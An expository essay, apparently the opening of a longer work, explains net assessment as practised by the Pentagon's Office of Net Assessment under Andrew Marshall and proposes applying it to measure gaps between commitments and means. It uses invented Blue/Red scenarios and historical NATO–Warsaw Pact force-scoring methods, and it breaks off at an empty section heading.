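# Net assessment as a way to measure gaps between commitments and capabilities

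## What net assessment is

Net assessment is a method for studying long-term competition between states, especially military competition. The analyst compares the forces, plans, habits and trends of two or more competitors and tries to work out who is gaining on whom, in what respects, and why. The method took shape in the US Department of Defense during the Cold War, in a small unit called the Office of Net Assessment (ONA). Andrew Marshall, an economist by training, was the method's main developer and ran the office for more than forty years.

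The word "net" comes from accounting. A business subtracts its costs from its gross revenue to get its net profit, and the owner needs both figures to judge how the business is doing. *Net Assessment* (Bracken, 2006) uses this comparison to explain the method. American planners call their own side Blue and the opponent Red, and a net assessment accounts for the actions of both. The analogy is loose because submarines and radar stations, unlike revenue and costs, have no common unit that would allow one to be subtracted from the other. The result is usually a military balance, which is a judgment, in numbers and words, of how two forces would fare against each other in a given region or type of war.

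The Department of Defense directive *Director of Net Assessment* (2009), which lists the duties of the office's head, officially defines net assessment as the "comparative analysis" of the military, technological, political, economic and other factors that make one country's armed forces stronger or weaker than another's. The analysis should alert senior defence officials to the problems and opportunities that matter most. *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) sums up the approach as comparative, diagnostic and forward-looking. The most important of these terms is "diagnostic", which means that a net assessment identifies what the problem is, how large it is, where it is heading and why, but leaves the remedy to others.

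Other writers define net assessment differently. Skypek cites Eliot Cohen, once a military assistant to the director, who defines it as "the appraisal of military balances". Skypek also cites Stephen Rosen, another former member of the office, who stressed how national security establishments interact in peace and war. A review from USAID, the US foreign aid agency, found enough disagreement in the literature to conclude that net assessment is best understood as a core set of practices. Bracken also calls it a practice and compares it to managing a business, which draws on accounting and marketing but is neither. According to Skypek, there are no textbooks and people learn the work mostly by apprenticeship. The method is hard to apply in a new field because there is no agreed procedure to copy.

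### The office

ONA is tiny by Pentagon standards. It has about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) put its cost at $10 million to $20 million a year when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it closed in March 2025. Hegseth restored it that October on a smaller budget. Even $20 million is about one dollar in every 42,500 of the Pentagon's $850 billion budget.

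Accounts differ on when the office began. Skypek traces it to a Pentagon directive of December 1971, while CNAS dates it to 1973, the year it got a director. Marshall became director on 18 October 1973. He served under every president from Richard Nixon to Barack Obama and retired on 2 January 2015, aged 93, as Defense News (2015) reported.

Under the 2009 directive, the director reports directly to the secretary and deputy secretary of defense. The director can also request reports and information from the rest of the department and must maintain a library of historical data on both foreign and American forces. Reporting directly lets an unwelcome finding reach the secretary before the officials it embarrasses can soften it. In a reorganisation in late 2013, however, the department moved ONA under the undersecretary for policy, as ExecutiveGov reported. A year later the U.S. Congress passed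 a law requiring the secretary to maintain an independent office whose head reports "without intervening authority" and needs no other official's approval to give the secretary a view. The Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment* (2020) revised the director's duties to fit the law.

### Four questions that people confuse

Skypek complains that many people who have heard of net assessment mistake it for a threat estimate. A threat estimate covers only Red, the opponent: how many bombers it has, where they are, and what it seems to intend. Bracken gives an example of how badly such an estimate can go wrong. In the 1950s the Soviet Union's Bison and Bear bombers had such unreliable engines that most would have failed over the Arctic and few could have reached the United States. Very few intelligence officials knew this, and secrecy rules stopped them from telling the analysts at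 the RAND Corporation, the research organisation where Marshall then worked. RAND's studies therefore overstated Soviet striking power, and their readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect it.

Better sharing of secrets would have corrected that estimate of Red, but it would not have shown how many of the remaining bombers could get past American radar and fighters, because that depends on Blue. Bracken attributes such failures to how large bureaucracies work. They cut big problems into pieces, and then everyone assumes that somebody else is putting the pieces back together. In this case, the intelligence agencies dealt with the opponent and the military dealt with the war plans. On his account, net assessment began as an attempt to put the pieces together in one place.

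Systems analysis helps a country choose among its own options. Given a fixed objective, such as destroying a certain set of targets, the analyst works out which mix of weapons achieves it at the lowest cost. This works well when the objective is clear and the quantities are known. Bracken objects that most problems that reach a net assessor lack that much structure, at least at first, and that analysts go wrong when they assume the opponent optimises too. The Soviet Union never matched its weapons efficiently to American weaknesses. Design bureaus with political clout or prestigious teams got a disproportionate share of the money, which is why a net assessor would study the bureaus. Analysts who read a carefully optimised plan into the resulting arsenal misjudged Soviet strategy.

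Net assessment and systems analysis differ partly in style, and the difference has grown over time. Bracken points out that operations research, the wartime field from which systems analysis developed, started with simple numbers and hard thinking. Its first study, an impromptu two-hour look at British fighter losses in the 1940 Battle of France, contributed to London's decision not to reinforce its army on the continent. The field later turned to elaborate mathematical models, while net assessors mostly stayed with scenarios, war games, trend data and considered judgment.

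Net assessment also differs from a financial audit, which checks whether the accounts are accurate and whether money went where the law allowed. A fleet can pass such an audit and still lose the war it was built for. Compliance checks have a similar limit, since an office can follow every required procedure and still misjudge China. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2020) described a planned check of this kind, on how far ONA had put in place policies and procedures that followed its own directive.

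Performance audits come closer to the subject of the later sections. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing after that office lost much of its workforce in 2025. It found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO could compare the office's duties with its available staff without looking at any foreign military.

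Net assessment compares the sides and examines how the comparison is changing. Skypek writes that its scenarios usually cover twenty to twenty-five years. The long horizon is meant to catch changes too slow to make news. Bracken gives the example of the number of Chinese missiles facing Taiwan, which rose from almost none to more than 800 in the twenty years before he wrote, though the increase in any single year was small enough to ignore.

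Numbers like these are only the start of a comparison. In 1940 the Germans beat French and British forces that outnumbered them overall by using what they had in new ways. Skypek, who takes this example from Marshall, adds that the larger force has won most wars, so the count still matters. Analysts have to weigh it alongside doctrine (how a force intends to fight), training, leadership and asymmetries, which are differences between the two sides that give one an advantage or make a like-for-like count misleading.

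### Commitments, means and shortfalls

Three more terms are needed for the rest of the discussion, and they do not come from ONA. A commitment is a stated promise to bring about or prevent something, by a given date or under given conditions. Means are the money, people, equipment, authority and time available to meet it. A shortfall is the difference between the two in a particular case:

shortfall = means required in a stated scenario − means available when they are needed

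Both halves of the formula are easy to get wrong. The capabilities available when they are needed are usually less than what the owner has on paper. A requirement can be defined only for a particular scenario, which somebody has to specify.

Suppose that Blue promises to send an ally ten warships within 30 days of an attack. The promise covers only the ships, but their purpose is to keep the ally's main port open. Blue owns exactly ten warships, but three are in dock for repairs at any given time, so only seven can arrive by day 30. Blue is therefore three ships short of what it literally promised, and it can discover this without knowing anything about Red.

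The ally, however, cares whether the port stays open. Whether seven or ten ships are enough depends on what Red can do to close it. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Scenario | Needed to keep the port open | Available by day 30 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red has only patrol boats | 5 warships | 7 warships | None; 2 to spare |
| Red has bought long-range anti-ship missiles | 14 warships | 7 warships | 7 warships |
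| Red mines the harbour entrance | 4 minesweepers | No minesweepers | 4 minesweepers |

Blue's fleet is the same in every row, so even an accurate inventory of its forces would not distinguish the three scenarios. In the first, Blue breaks the letter of its pledge but still does what the ally wanted. In the second, Blue could repair all ten ships, keep its pledge exactly, and still lose the port. The third is an asymmetry, in which Red has chosen not to compete in warships and no number of additional warships would help Blue.

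Red will also react while Blue makes up the difference. If Blue orders seven more warships, Red may order more missiles, raising Blue's requirement again before the ships are finished. This is why Bracken places opponents' anticipated reactions at the origin of net assessment.

Equipment is also only one kind of means. If Blue's parliament must vote before the fleet sails, and the debate takes three weeks and the voyage two, nothing arrives by day 30, whatever the state of the dockyards. The shortfall is in authority and time, and a larger shipbuilding budget would not reduce it. A sensible assessment therefore measures the shortfall separately for each kind of means, since plenty of one may not make up for a lack of another.

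The parties to a commitment often don't notice a large shortfall by themselves. A country can keep its reputation for being able to meet its commitments long after it has lost the ability. Bracken recalls that the journalist John Gunther, after interviewing leaders in six countries and territories in the summer of 1941, reported as common knowledge that Britain was the strongest military power in Asia. That had been true for about a century, but within months the war with Japan showed that Britain was a distant third, behind the United States and Japan.

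### From comparing rivals to checking promises

ONA was built to compare the United States with its rivals, and its main task under the 2009 directive is comparison with "other countries or groups of countries". The directive does not charge the director with checking whether the department can do what it has promised. The closest clause covers providing objective analyses of policy, strategy, goals and objectives, on request or where necessary. An analyst could take that as permission to ask whether the department has the means to meet a goal, but the clause does not require it.

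Air & Space Forces Magazine says Marshall's reports identified "capability gaps", by which it means vulnerabilities that a smart adversary could exploit. These gaps were relative to Red, although the term could suggest a gap between commitments and capabilities. The magazine also says the reports recommended ways to close them, which is in tension with the claims of Bracken and Skypek that net assessors diagnose and seldom prescribe. Outsiders can hardly settle the point because, according to the magazine, few of the reports had more than a dozen readers.

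Using the method to audit promises is therefore an extension of it. There is some precedent for this, since Bracken thinks net assessment is worth trying on any problem that involves competition, and one of his examples is the Army against a contractor. He also makes two points about ends and means that apply to promises as readily as to rivalries. He warns that a strategy which ignores organisation, personnel and technology becomes "a set of isolated hopes", and he wants analysts to ask where their own organisation's current trends will lead if nobody intervenes.

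Still, how a country compares with its rivals is a different question from whether it can do what it has promised. A country may be stronger than every rival and have promised more than it can deliver, while a weak country may have promised little and be able to deliver all of it. Even in military affairs, where an opponent's strength helps determine what a promise requires, answering one question does not answer the other.

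The question arises for AI because companies and governments have promised to detect, contain or prevent certain dangers from AI systems, and keeping those promises takes staff, computing power, authority and time. The systems also become more capable while the safety work is going on, so resources that were enough at the time of a promise may be too little when it falls due.

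## The method as its founders wrote it down

Marshall worked out much of the thinking behind net assessment at RAND, years before he had an office in which to practise it. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (Marshall, 1966), written for a meeting of political scientists in New York, he complained that the subject had many problems and hardly any accepted methods. He also made two arguments that recur in the later papers, that military power exists only in relation to a particular opponent and that a country's forces are the work of large organisations, which do not make decisions as one sensible person would.

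### Power against whom?

People in 1966 often said that American forces were stronger than they had been in 1960. Marshall could not tell what this meant, since other countries had been arming too. He thought a useful estimate would describe what one country's forces could do against another's in particular circumstances, which planners call contingencies. He was not even sure that anyone could rank countries on a single scale. One country's army might be able to overrun a neighbor, and the neighbor's navy might be able to starve an island into surrender, yet the first country's army would have no way to reach the island.

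Most published estimates avoided these problems. The yearly survey from the Institute for Strategic Studies listed each country's troops, divisions, ships, missiles and budgets, and left readers to judge the balance. Marshall found the survey very useful, but he called tables of this kind an "evasion" of the problem, because they do not show what one side could do to the other. Readers come to assume that equal forces mean equal power, and Marshall's usual counterexample was the fall of France in 1940. Totals for alliances are even less informative, because the members train to different standards and may want different things in a crisis.

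He knew of two attempts that did better, systems analysis and a way of mapping supply. Analysts had mapped how far inland the United States and China could each keep a fixed number of units supplied in parts of Asia, given the existing roads, railways and ports. The points where the two countries were equal lay surprisingly deep in the continent, even near India's northern border, which a count of Chinese and American divisions would not have shown.

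Marshall thought a full estimate needed a description of one's own forces, now and in the future, the same for the opponent, and a way to calculate who would win in each contingency. Systems analysts came closest because they tried to work out the results of battles, but they had little besides their own opinions to go on when deciding how much each contingency mattered.

### Why the founders distrusted large models

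The calculations available in 1966 tended to assume that both sides would handle their forces equally well. Marshall thought military history showed this was unlikely. He wanted estimates that allowed for the usual amount of "human error, misguided doctrine, and stodgy planning", but nobody knew how to make them.

Marshall's deeper objection was to the usual Western assumption that Soviet leaders adopted a doctrine and then bought weapons to suit it. He and his colleague Joseph Loftus studied how the Soviet Union had acquired its forces since 1945 and found that doctrine and forces had not changed together. Soviet military journals stagnated under Stalin, yet nearly all of the atomic, missile and air defence programmes began in those years. In the middle 1950s officers argued a great deal about doctrine, but the forces barely changed. Marshall also suspected that a Soviet tank marshal who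 wrote against relying on rockets was mostly speaking for the tank forces, and that analysts had misread the article as one man's considered opinion.

RAND had a planning game called SAFE, in which players on each side designed forces within a budget. The results never looked like real forces, because the players scrapped obsolete weapons too fast, spent too much on new equipment and research, and spent too little on wages and upkeep. Each player's force also served one purpose, whereas real forces are a compromise among many. The players were intelligent and free to plan as they liked within the budget, so a model that assumed efficient planning would go wrong in the same direction.

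Marshall looked to research on business firms for something better, especially Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. In this account, senior managers choose among the few options their subordinates send up, and often take the first acceptable one. Firms avoid problems that are hard to calculate and draw sweeping lessons from one memorable success or failure. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), Marshall visited Harvard Business School in the mid-1960s to exchange ideas with management experts. James Schlesinger, the RAND colleague who later brought him into the Pentagon, went with him.

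The avoidance of hard calculations explained a habit Marshall called the symmetry syndrome. When an opponent buys bombers, a country tends to buy more bombers too, although air defences might be a better answer. Copying spares planners from working out who would win and leaves them free to fight for budgets and careers, their pressing problems in peacetime.

The same habit affected diplomacy. At a 1958 conference on surprise attack, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers, while Soviet delegates held that any attack would begin with ground troop movements. Each side tried to persuade the other. Marshall thought the West could have offered to let the Soviets monitor Western troops in exchange for monitoring Soviet missiles. Nobody proposed this because everyone assumed that a fair agreement had to be symmetrical.

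Mirror-imaging is the closely related error of assuming that an opponent thinks and measures as you do. In a 1982 article that Skypek quotes, Marshall warned that Soviet planners probably made different assumptions about how a war would go and judged forces by different measures. An American calculation could therefore be correct and still give a poor idea of what would deter Moscow. Skypek adds the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that when a rival ignores a signal, leaders often conclude that it rejected the message, when it may never have received it.

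Existing weapons and contracts largely fix a country's forces for about four or five years. Marshall wrote that forecasting beyond that would require an understanding of military bureaucracies that nobody had. Net assessors later used scenarios set twenty years ahead or more. They argue that this doesn't contradict Marshall, because a scenario explores a plausible future and does not predict one. That is reasonable, but it also makes the scenarios very hard to judge as right or wrong.

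### The Net Evaluation Subcommittee

The US government had already tried something similar. In January 1953, as Dwight Eisenhower was taking office, the National Security Council set up a small group to estimate the effects of a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. It became permanent in 1955 as the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, under the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. Every year its members worked through an imagined war, usually set no more than two years ahead.

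After reading their report of January 1956, Eisenhower wrote in his diary of almost total economic collapse and the loss of the whole federal government. About 65 per cent of the population would need medical care, and most of them would have no chance of getting it. The staff later studied questions more closely related to planning. One study, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SIOP 62 Brief* (1961) describes in connection with the nuclear war plan, compared how well threats against military targets and threats against cities and industry would deter an attack.

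Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, had the subcommittee abolished. He argued in December 1964 that it duplicated work done elsewhere in the Pentagon and that its last report was an inadequate basis for planning. Skypek considers the timing unfortunate. The test ban treaty of 1963 had just made Soviet nuclear work harder to monitor, and by the end of the decade officials were again asking where the two countries stood. Marshall wrote in 1973 that the subcommittee had considerably influenced how top officials saw the nuclear balance. He and McNamara may both have been right, since a report can impress a president without being much use for planning.

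### The founding papers, 1971 to 1973

President Nixon disliked the intelligence he was getting on Soviet forces. In November 1971 he created a Net Assessment Group under Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, and Marshall left RAND to run it. An early statement of what he wanted to do is a memorandum to Kissinger of 15 March 1972, which the official documentary history *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume II* reprints. It offered Kissinger a choice of four kinds of work:

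- ordinary intelligence reports on what other countries could do and meant to do;
- systems analysis, which tended to define its problems narrowly;
- studies that estimated a military balance from the results of hypothetical battles;
- longer analyses of the competition itself, including how competitive the United States was and how other countries saw the great powers' prospects.

Marshall thought all four should continue but wanted his group to concentrate on the longer analyses. He warned that they would take sustained effort and might not produce useful results for a year or more. He also admitted that he had almost no staff, and that the Pentagon was starting its own net assessment projects, partly to pre-empt his.

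A year of obstruction followed. *Program for National Net Assessment* (Kissinger, 1973), a declassified file that includes Marshall's own chronology, records that he proposed a first set of studies in August 1972. A month later Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected to several departments running the work jointly and pointed out that no well-understood method existed. Marshall suggested a short study to define one, but Kissinger put it off until after the November election. By March 1973 Marshall was telling Kissinger that a committee on how to do net assessment was "not likely to produce much of value" and would mainly be useful as a ploy to get the departments involved. He preferred to begin a real study with Laird's successor, Elliot Richardson, though he also listed giving up as an option.

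Kissinger ordered the definitional study even though Marshall, who would chair the group conducting it, had expected little from it. *National Security Study Memorandum 178* (Kissinger, 1973), dated 29 March, gave the group until 15 May to define the process, discuss methods and set out procedures. The group produced the nearest thing net assessment has to an official founding definition.

Marshall contributed a memorandum, dated 10 April, with four questions for the analyst to answer: does the United States have a problem, how big is it, is it getting better or worse, and what are its underlying causes? He wanted the analyst to diagnose problems and opportunities, not recommend actions. The committee agreed. A note to Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*, which approved the programme that June, summarises the committee's report and gives "diagnosis" as the primary role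 of net assessment. On methods, the committee only endorsed the tools that the government's national security studies already used, so an analyst could learn from the report what to deliver but very little about how to produce it.

Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made that complaint in his comments of 31 May. He said that the concept was still ill-defined and that civilians should not assess military matters, which belonged to the Joint Chiefs. Precedent supported him, since one of his predecessors had chaired Eisenhower's subcommittee. Marshall told Kissinger that everyone except Moorer found the proposed process suitable. Marshall expected the dispute over jurisdiction to end if Schlesinger, who was about to become defense secretary, put net assessment in his immediate office.

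Eliot Cohen, writing in 1990, gave a fuller defence of civilian control. He argued that officers change jobs every two or three years, which is too often for this kind of work, and that civilians find it easier to keep the policymaker's point of view. He added that officers are reluctant to ask awkward political questions because they tend to see themselves as apolitical experts. These are good reasons for civilian leadership, but neither man answered Moorer's complaint about the definition. Laird had made much the same complaint, and William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, also wanted a clearer statement of the mission, although he supported Marshall.

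The memoranda are good evidence of what Marshall intended. But he wrote them while asking for staff, access and a place in the bureaucracy, so he naturally presented the idea at its best. He also wrote them before there were any national net assessments to check against events, so they cannot show that the method works.

The first assessment began on 1 September, when Kissinger told the Pentagon in *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (Kissinger, 1973) to compare the costs and capabilities of American and Soviet forces. The Pentagon was to start with ground forces and report on those within two months. In late November the power to commission assessments passed to the defense secretary, whose new director of net assessment was Marshall.

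### An assessment step by step

Skypek has since turned the founders' ideas into an outline. Half of it covers the setting, which includes trends, doctrine, perceptions and scenarios, and the other half is the judgment of the balance. The analyst chooses the order, but must first decide whether to assess a region or a type of force, and which measures to use. An invented regional case shows what each step adds.

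Suppose Blue holds a mountain valley that Red claims. Blue has 600 tanks and Red has 400, so Blue would lead by three to two in a table of forces. The analyst starts with politics. Red wants only the valley and cannot sustain a long war. The analyst therefore has to judge whether Red could take the valley and dig in before Blue stopped it.

Trends come next. Ten years ago Blue had 700 tanks and Red had 300. Blue has been losing ten a year and Red has been gaining ten, so at this rate each will have 500 in ten years, and in twenty Red will have 600 and Blue 400. Transport has changed faster. Red's railway to the valley could deliver 20 tanks a day ten years ago and can deliver 60 now, while Blue's has stayed at 30.

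The two sides have sharply different doctrines. In its exercises, Red rehearses a five-day drive, after which the troops dig in and the diplomats propose a ceasefire. Blue keeps 100 tanks in the valley. It plans to bring up the rest by rail and counter-attack in the third week.

Together, these facts show that Red has an early advantage, which is not apparent from the totals. If both sides start moving on the same day, Red will have 300 tanks in the valley by day five and Blue will have 250. Each side will have 400 on day ten. Blue will not have all 600 of its tanks there until day 17, long after Red plans to stop fighting.

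The analyst also asks how each side sees the balance. Blue's generals count all their tanks and believe the lead deters Red, while Red's generals count only the tanks that could be in the valley on day five. If Blue assumes that Red uses the same measure, it is mirror-imaging, and its annual tank parade may not be sending the message Blue intends.

Scenarios then test how much the answer depends on warning and time. The table shows the position on the fifth day after Red starts to move, ignoring losses.

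| Scenario | Red's tanks in the valley | Blue's tanks in the valley | Red to Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, both start together | 300 | 250 | 1.2 |
| Today, Blue starts two days late | 300 | 190 | 1.6 |
| Today, Blue starts five days early | 300 | 400 | 0.75 |
| In 20 years on current trends, both start together | 600 | 250 | 2.4 |
| In 20 years on current trends, Blue starts two days late | 600 | 190 | 3.2 |

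Soldiers have a rule of thumb that an attacker needs a local advantage of three to one. By that rule, Blue is safe today even if it reacts late, but in twenty years it could lose the valley by reacting two days late. Marshall listed the rule among the crude measures of his time, and a careful analyst would not base a conclusion on it. The direction of change is clearer than the exact point at which Blue would be in danger.

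The remaining step is to judge the balance, which in Skypek's outline covers opportunities, third countries and questions that need more work. Red's advantage depends on one railway that crosses one bridge, which is an opportunity for Blue. Blue's ally could send 100 tanks, but not before day eight. Nobody knows whether Red can unload 60 tanks a day in winter.

The analyst can now answer Marshall's four questions. Blue has a problem, though it can't be seen from the tank totals. The problem is modest today, a shortfall of 50 tanks on day five, or 110 if Blue reacts late. It is getting worse, since ten years ago Red could have brought only 100 tanks against Blue's 250. The main cause is that Red has improved its railway and Blue has not.

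The assessment stops there and leaves the choice of response to Blue's ministers, who could widen their own railway, station more tanks in the valley, buy missiles to destroy the bridge or negotiate over the border. One advantage of this restraint is that the analyst has no favourite programme to protect. It also helped the office to survive. A writer in Defense One (2019) wrote that the office's assessments gave no clear guidelines for immediate action, and that it flourished because, in narrow bureaucratic terms, it "threatened no one". The drawback is that a minister with no interest in the problem can read an excellent diagnosis without acting on it.

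### Bracken's six perspectives

Bracken describes the method as six ways of looking at a problem. They overlap with Skypek's outline but are more like habits of mind than steps, and each would add something to the valley case.

Analyzing strategic interaction means asking how the opponent will respond. If Blue doubled its garrison to 200 tanks, it would lead 350 to 300 on day five, unless Red bought more railway wagons or decided to attack before the reinforcements arrived. Bracken says that game theory, the mathematics of such moves and countermoves, has never been much use to net assessors. They think a country's response depends on how its departments divide up the problem, which the formal models leave out.

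Red's railway has gained capacity for only four more tanks a day each year, but it stands out over a longer time span. Bracken warns of a "tyranny of small decisions", in which a government makes a series of reasonable short-term choices and ends up in a position it would never have chosen.

Bracken also urges analysts to look for important questions that nobody has studied, because even a little thought about them can be useful. Blue may have many studies of how Red would attack, for example, but none of what to do if Red offers a ceasefire on day five. Bracken recounts that Herman Kahn, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, told a Pentagon audience in the 1970s that his institute had the world's experts on ending a nuclear war. When an official challenged him, Kahn replied that two junior people had worked on it for a couple of days, which was more thought than the whole Department of Defense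 had given it.

The method also considers how bureaucracies behave. Suppose Red's mining ministry built the railway to carry ore. An analyst would be wrong to take it as proof of a plan to invade, but would still need to account for what else it can carry. Blue's railway belongs to a transport ministry that has no reason to spend money on moving tanks.

Bracken illustrates asymmetries with the car industry. In the 1970s, General Motors watched Ford and Chrysler, which used the same technology and hired from the same labour markets. It overlooked Toyota and Nissan, which managed production and inventories quite differently and later took much of its market. Blue's tank officers are likewise inclined to study Red's tank officers, although Red's railway engineers have done more to change the balance.

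Finally, a strategy has many parts that must work together. Bracken gives "strong military second to none" as an example of a slogan too broad to disagree with. Blue could have the largest tank force in the region and still lose the valley because it lacked trains, or permission to move them before the shooting starts. Strategy also involves more than rivalry. If both countries mainly want the valley's ore, a settlement over the mine might matter more than the tanks.

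Two competent analysts could apply all six perspectives to the valley and still disagree about how worried Blue should be. Neither Bracken's list nor Skypek's outline specifies how much weight to give the railway, the warning time or the three-to-one rule. This is a weakness if the results are meant to be reproducible, and it helps explain why people learned the work by apprenticeship and not from a textbook.

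### A lesson from Marshall

Marshall's February 1974 memorandum to Rear Admiral Harry Train, *Comments on the US/Soviet Navy Net Assessment* (Department of Defense, 1974), gives some idea of how he taught. In it, he reviewed the Navy's attempt to compare the American and Soviet fleets. He agreed with the assessment's general message but thought that anyone moderately expert could find flaws in its measures.

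The Navy had counted American aircraft carriers one for one against Soviet ships armed with missiles, and had left out submarines that carried torpedoes. One of its graphs showed the balance swinging sharply in America's favour as soon as a new missile, Harpoon, came into service. Marshall asked why the Navy had not done this before if it was that easy, and whether the Soviets would "stand still and let this happen to them." He was also surprised to read that the Soviet Union could build ships faster, since the United States had produced about 1.5 million tons of naval vessels from 1968 to 1972 and the Soviet Union about half a million.

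Marshall also objected to a scenario naval analysts liked to study, a war fought entirely at sea in which nobody bombed a port and the Navy had to meet every threat alone. He suspected it was a product of how analysts had worked in the 1960s. It gave the Navy a reason to buy anti-submarine forces that would be little help in the wars he thought politically plausible, such as a short one in Europe. It also left out the Air Force fighters in Iceland and Norway that could shoot down Soviet bombers on their way to the fleet.

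Marshall was willing to use numbers. He suggested plotting how many tons of explosives each navy could deliver at each distance from its ships, so that carriers and missile ships would appear on one scale. He also went beyond diagnosis, writing that the Navy needed more numerous and flexible offensive forces and should look at whole families of weapons instead of relying on Harpoon. These were comments on a draft, not a finished assessment, but they suggest that diagnosis was harder to separate from prescription in practice than in a founding memorandum.

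Marshall was also "not sure that equality or parity" with the Soviet fleet would let the United States meet its objectives, because the country had promised to carry troops and supplies across oceans and protect them on the way. The Soviet navy had the easier job of disrupting those shipments.

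## Comparing forces: NATO and the Warsaw Pact

The Soviet Union had the easier task at sea but the harder one on land in Europe. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the alliance of the United States, Canada and much of western Europe, only had to defend its territory. It could hope to do so with fewer troops than the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in eastern Europe, would need to capture it.

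NATO's members had promised since 1949 to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The promise mattered most in the Central Region, where West Germany's eastern border ran for about 800 kilometres. *The NATO Central Region and the Balance of Uncertainty* argues that the alliance could risk only the most minor loss of territory there, and only the most limited use of nuclear weapons, without defeating its own purpose. NATO might meet that standard with a smaller force than the Pact's, but even an equal force might fail if it was in the wrong place.

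Most public argument began with totals. Lussier (1988), in *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, cited Pentagon figures of 230 Pact divisions against NATO's 121, and 52,000 Pact tanks against NATO's 24,250. These figures excluded France and Spain. Lussier also gave a count of active ground troops that included both countries and limited the Pact to forces bound for the Central Region. By that count, NATO had slightly more troops, 2,385,000 to the Pact's 2,292,000. The comparison favored NATO because it limited only the Pact's total to one region.

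Divisions were also a poor unit of measurement. An American heavy division had more than 16,000 soldiers and a Soviet tank division about 10,500. Some divisions had 300 tanks and some had none.

### Scoring weapons and divisions

The US Army's answer was to score every weapon. It first compared each weapon with a standard one of the same type, which gave a weapon effectiveness index. The American M60A1 tank was the standard for tanks, with an index of 1.00, and the newer M1A1 got 1.34. The Army then gave each type of weapon a weight, the weighted unit value, for its contribution to the whole unit. In defence, a tank had a weight of 94 and a rifle about 4. Adding everything up gave a score for the division, which analysts divided by the score of an American armoured division:

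unit score = sum of (number of weapons × effectiveness index × weight of that type)

armoured division equivalents = unit score ÷ score of a US armoured division

Lussier scores an illustrative division with 150 M60A3 tanks, each with an index of 1.11, and 150 M1s, each with an index of 1.31. Together they count as 363 standard tanks, which at 94 points each contribute 34,122 points. Helicopters, artillery, rifles and other weapons bring the division's total to 122,305. The standard American division scores 130,458, so this one is worth 0.94 of an armoured division equivalent.

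In the Central Region, the Pact could eventually assemble 121 divisions and NATO 72. The scores converted these to 75 and 49 division equivalents, which cut the Pact's advantage from about 1.7 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. NATO gained because its divisions were larger and its weapons were generally better.

The scores look more objective than they were. A secret article in CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1979), which the agency released in 2007, gives one formula for tanks:

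tank index = 0.60 × firepower + 0.15 × mobility + 0.25 × survivability

The weights came from polling American soldiers, who tended to value firepower above everything else. Firepower was a weighted sum of seven ratings, from the chance of a kill (weighted at 59 per cent) to the steadiness of the gun on the move (2 per cent). The Soviet T-72 tank is rated 37 per cent better than the M60A1 in one list in the article, but only about 18 per cent better in a chart from another study.

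Adding the scores caused further trouble because the method counts the thousandth rifle as much as the first, and enough rifles will always equal a tank. In Lussier's example, 500 armoured personnel carriers contribute 15,000 points and all of the artillery contributes 9,504. Supply trucks, radar, training and morale contribute nothing. According to *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the NATO/Pact Central Region Balance* (Davis, 1988), enthusiasts for firepower had used such scores to "prove" that infantry divisions were a waste of money because they cost so much per equivalent, although light infantry could be more useful than tanks in some parts of Germany.

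### Measuring change, and measuring oneself

Scoring was more useful for following a trend. Phillip Karber of the BDM Corporation, a defence contractor, used it to compare the two alliances in 1965 and 1977. One of his team's reports was part of "Net Assessment Project 186", which has the same number as Kissinger's order for the first national net assessment. This suggests that Marshall's office was the client, although the CIA article says only that the Department of Defense paid for the work.

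Intelligence estimates had shown little change in the usual measures over those twelve years, and the numbers of men and divisions had hardly moved. But Karber's team found that the equipment had changed a great deal. When both number and quality were counted, the Pact's lead grew from 2.2:1 to 2.5:1 in tanks, from 1.4:1 to 1.7:1 in artillery, and from 1.1:1 to 1.6:1 in guided antitank missiles. NATO's total score rose by 42 per cent and the Pact's by 69 per cent, leaving the Pact ahead by 1.85:1. These figures imply that its lead in 1965 was about 1.55:1.

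James Carson, a CIA analyst writing at about the same time, put the ratio at 1.7 to 1. Some of the uncertainty was about American forces, even for an analyst who could describe a Soviet division in detail. Major General Paul Gorman, who wrote the CIA article, had taken command of an American mechanised division in Germany a month before Carson's paper appeared. Carson's table gave such a division 270 tanks, but Gorman wrote that the figure for his should have been 392.

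Gorman blamed the practice of studying Soviet forces (Red) separately from American forces (Blue), which net assessment was supposed to end. He had asked an office at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency to update a chart that compared the thickness of Soviet tank armour with the penetrating power of American antitank weapons. The office told him it had no access to Blue data and that "net assessment" was outside its charter.

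Even an accurate trend does not show whether a force is large enough. Marshall had raised this in the Department of Defense memorandum on the Navy's assessment, where he called the Navy's measures "rather crude". The Navy's graphs showed the American fleet shrinking relative to the Soviet one, but not whether the Soviets had reached parity, because nobody knew how to put the two curves on one absolute scale. Some graphs compared one ratio with another, and Marshall wanted the actual size of each force printed beside every point.

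He thought crude counts could err in either direction. He was sure that a simple count of anti-submarine forces greatly understated the American advantage. He suggested weighting each ship or aircraft by its chance of a kill in a standard situation, a method similar to the Army's for tanks.

Marshall also questioned the task on which the count was based. The Navy said it had to ship enough supplies for the army in Europe to fight a conventional war for as long as the Soviets could. Intelligence suggested that the Soviets were planning for a war of a few weeks, in which cargo aircraft might matter more than ships. Marshall doubted that shipping would make much difference even in 90 days. In a footnote, he complained that people who judged an opponent only by its capabilities usually credited it with capabilities it lacked, such as perfect intelligence or a perfectly united leadership.

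### What a week's delay could do

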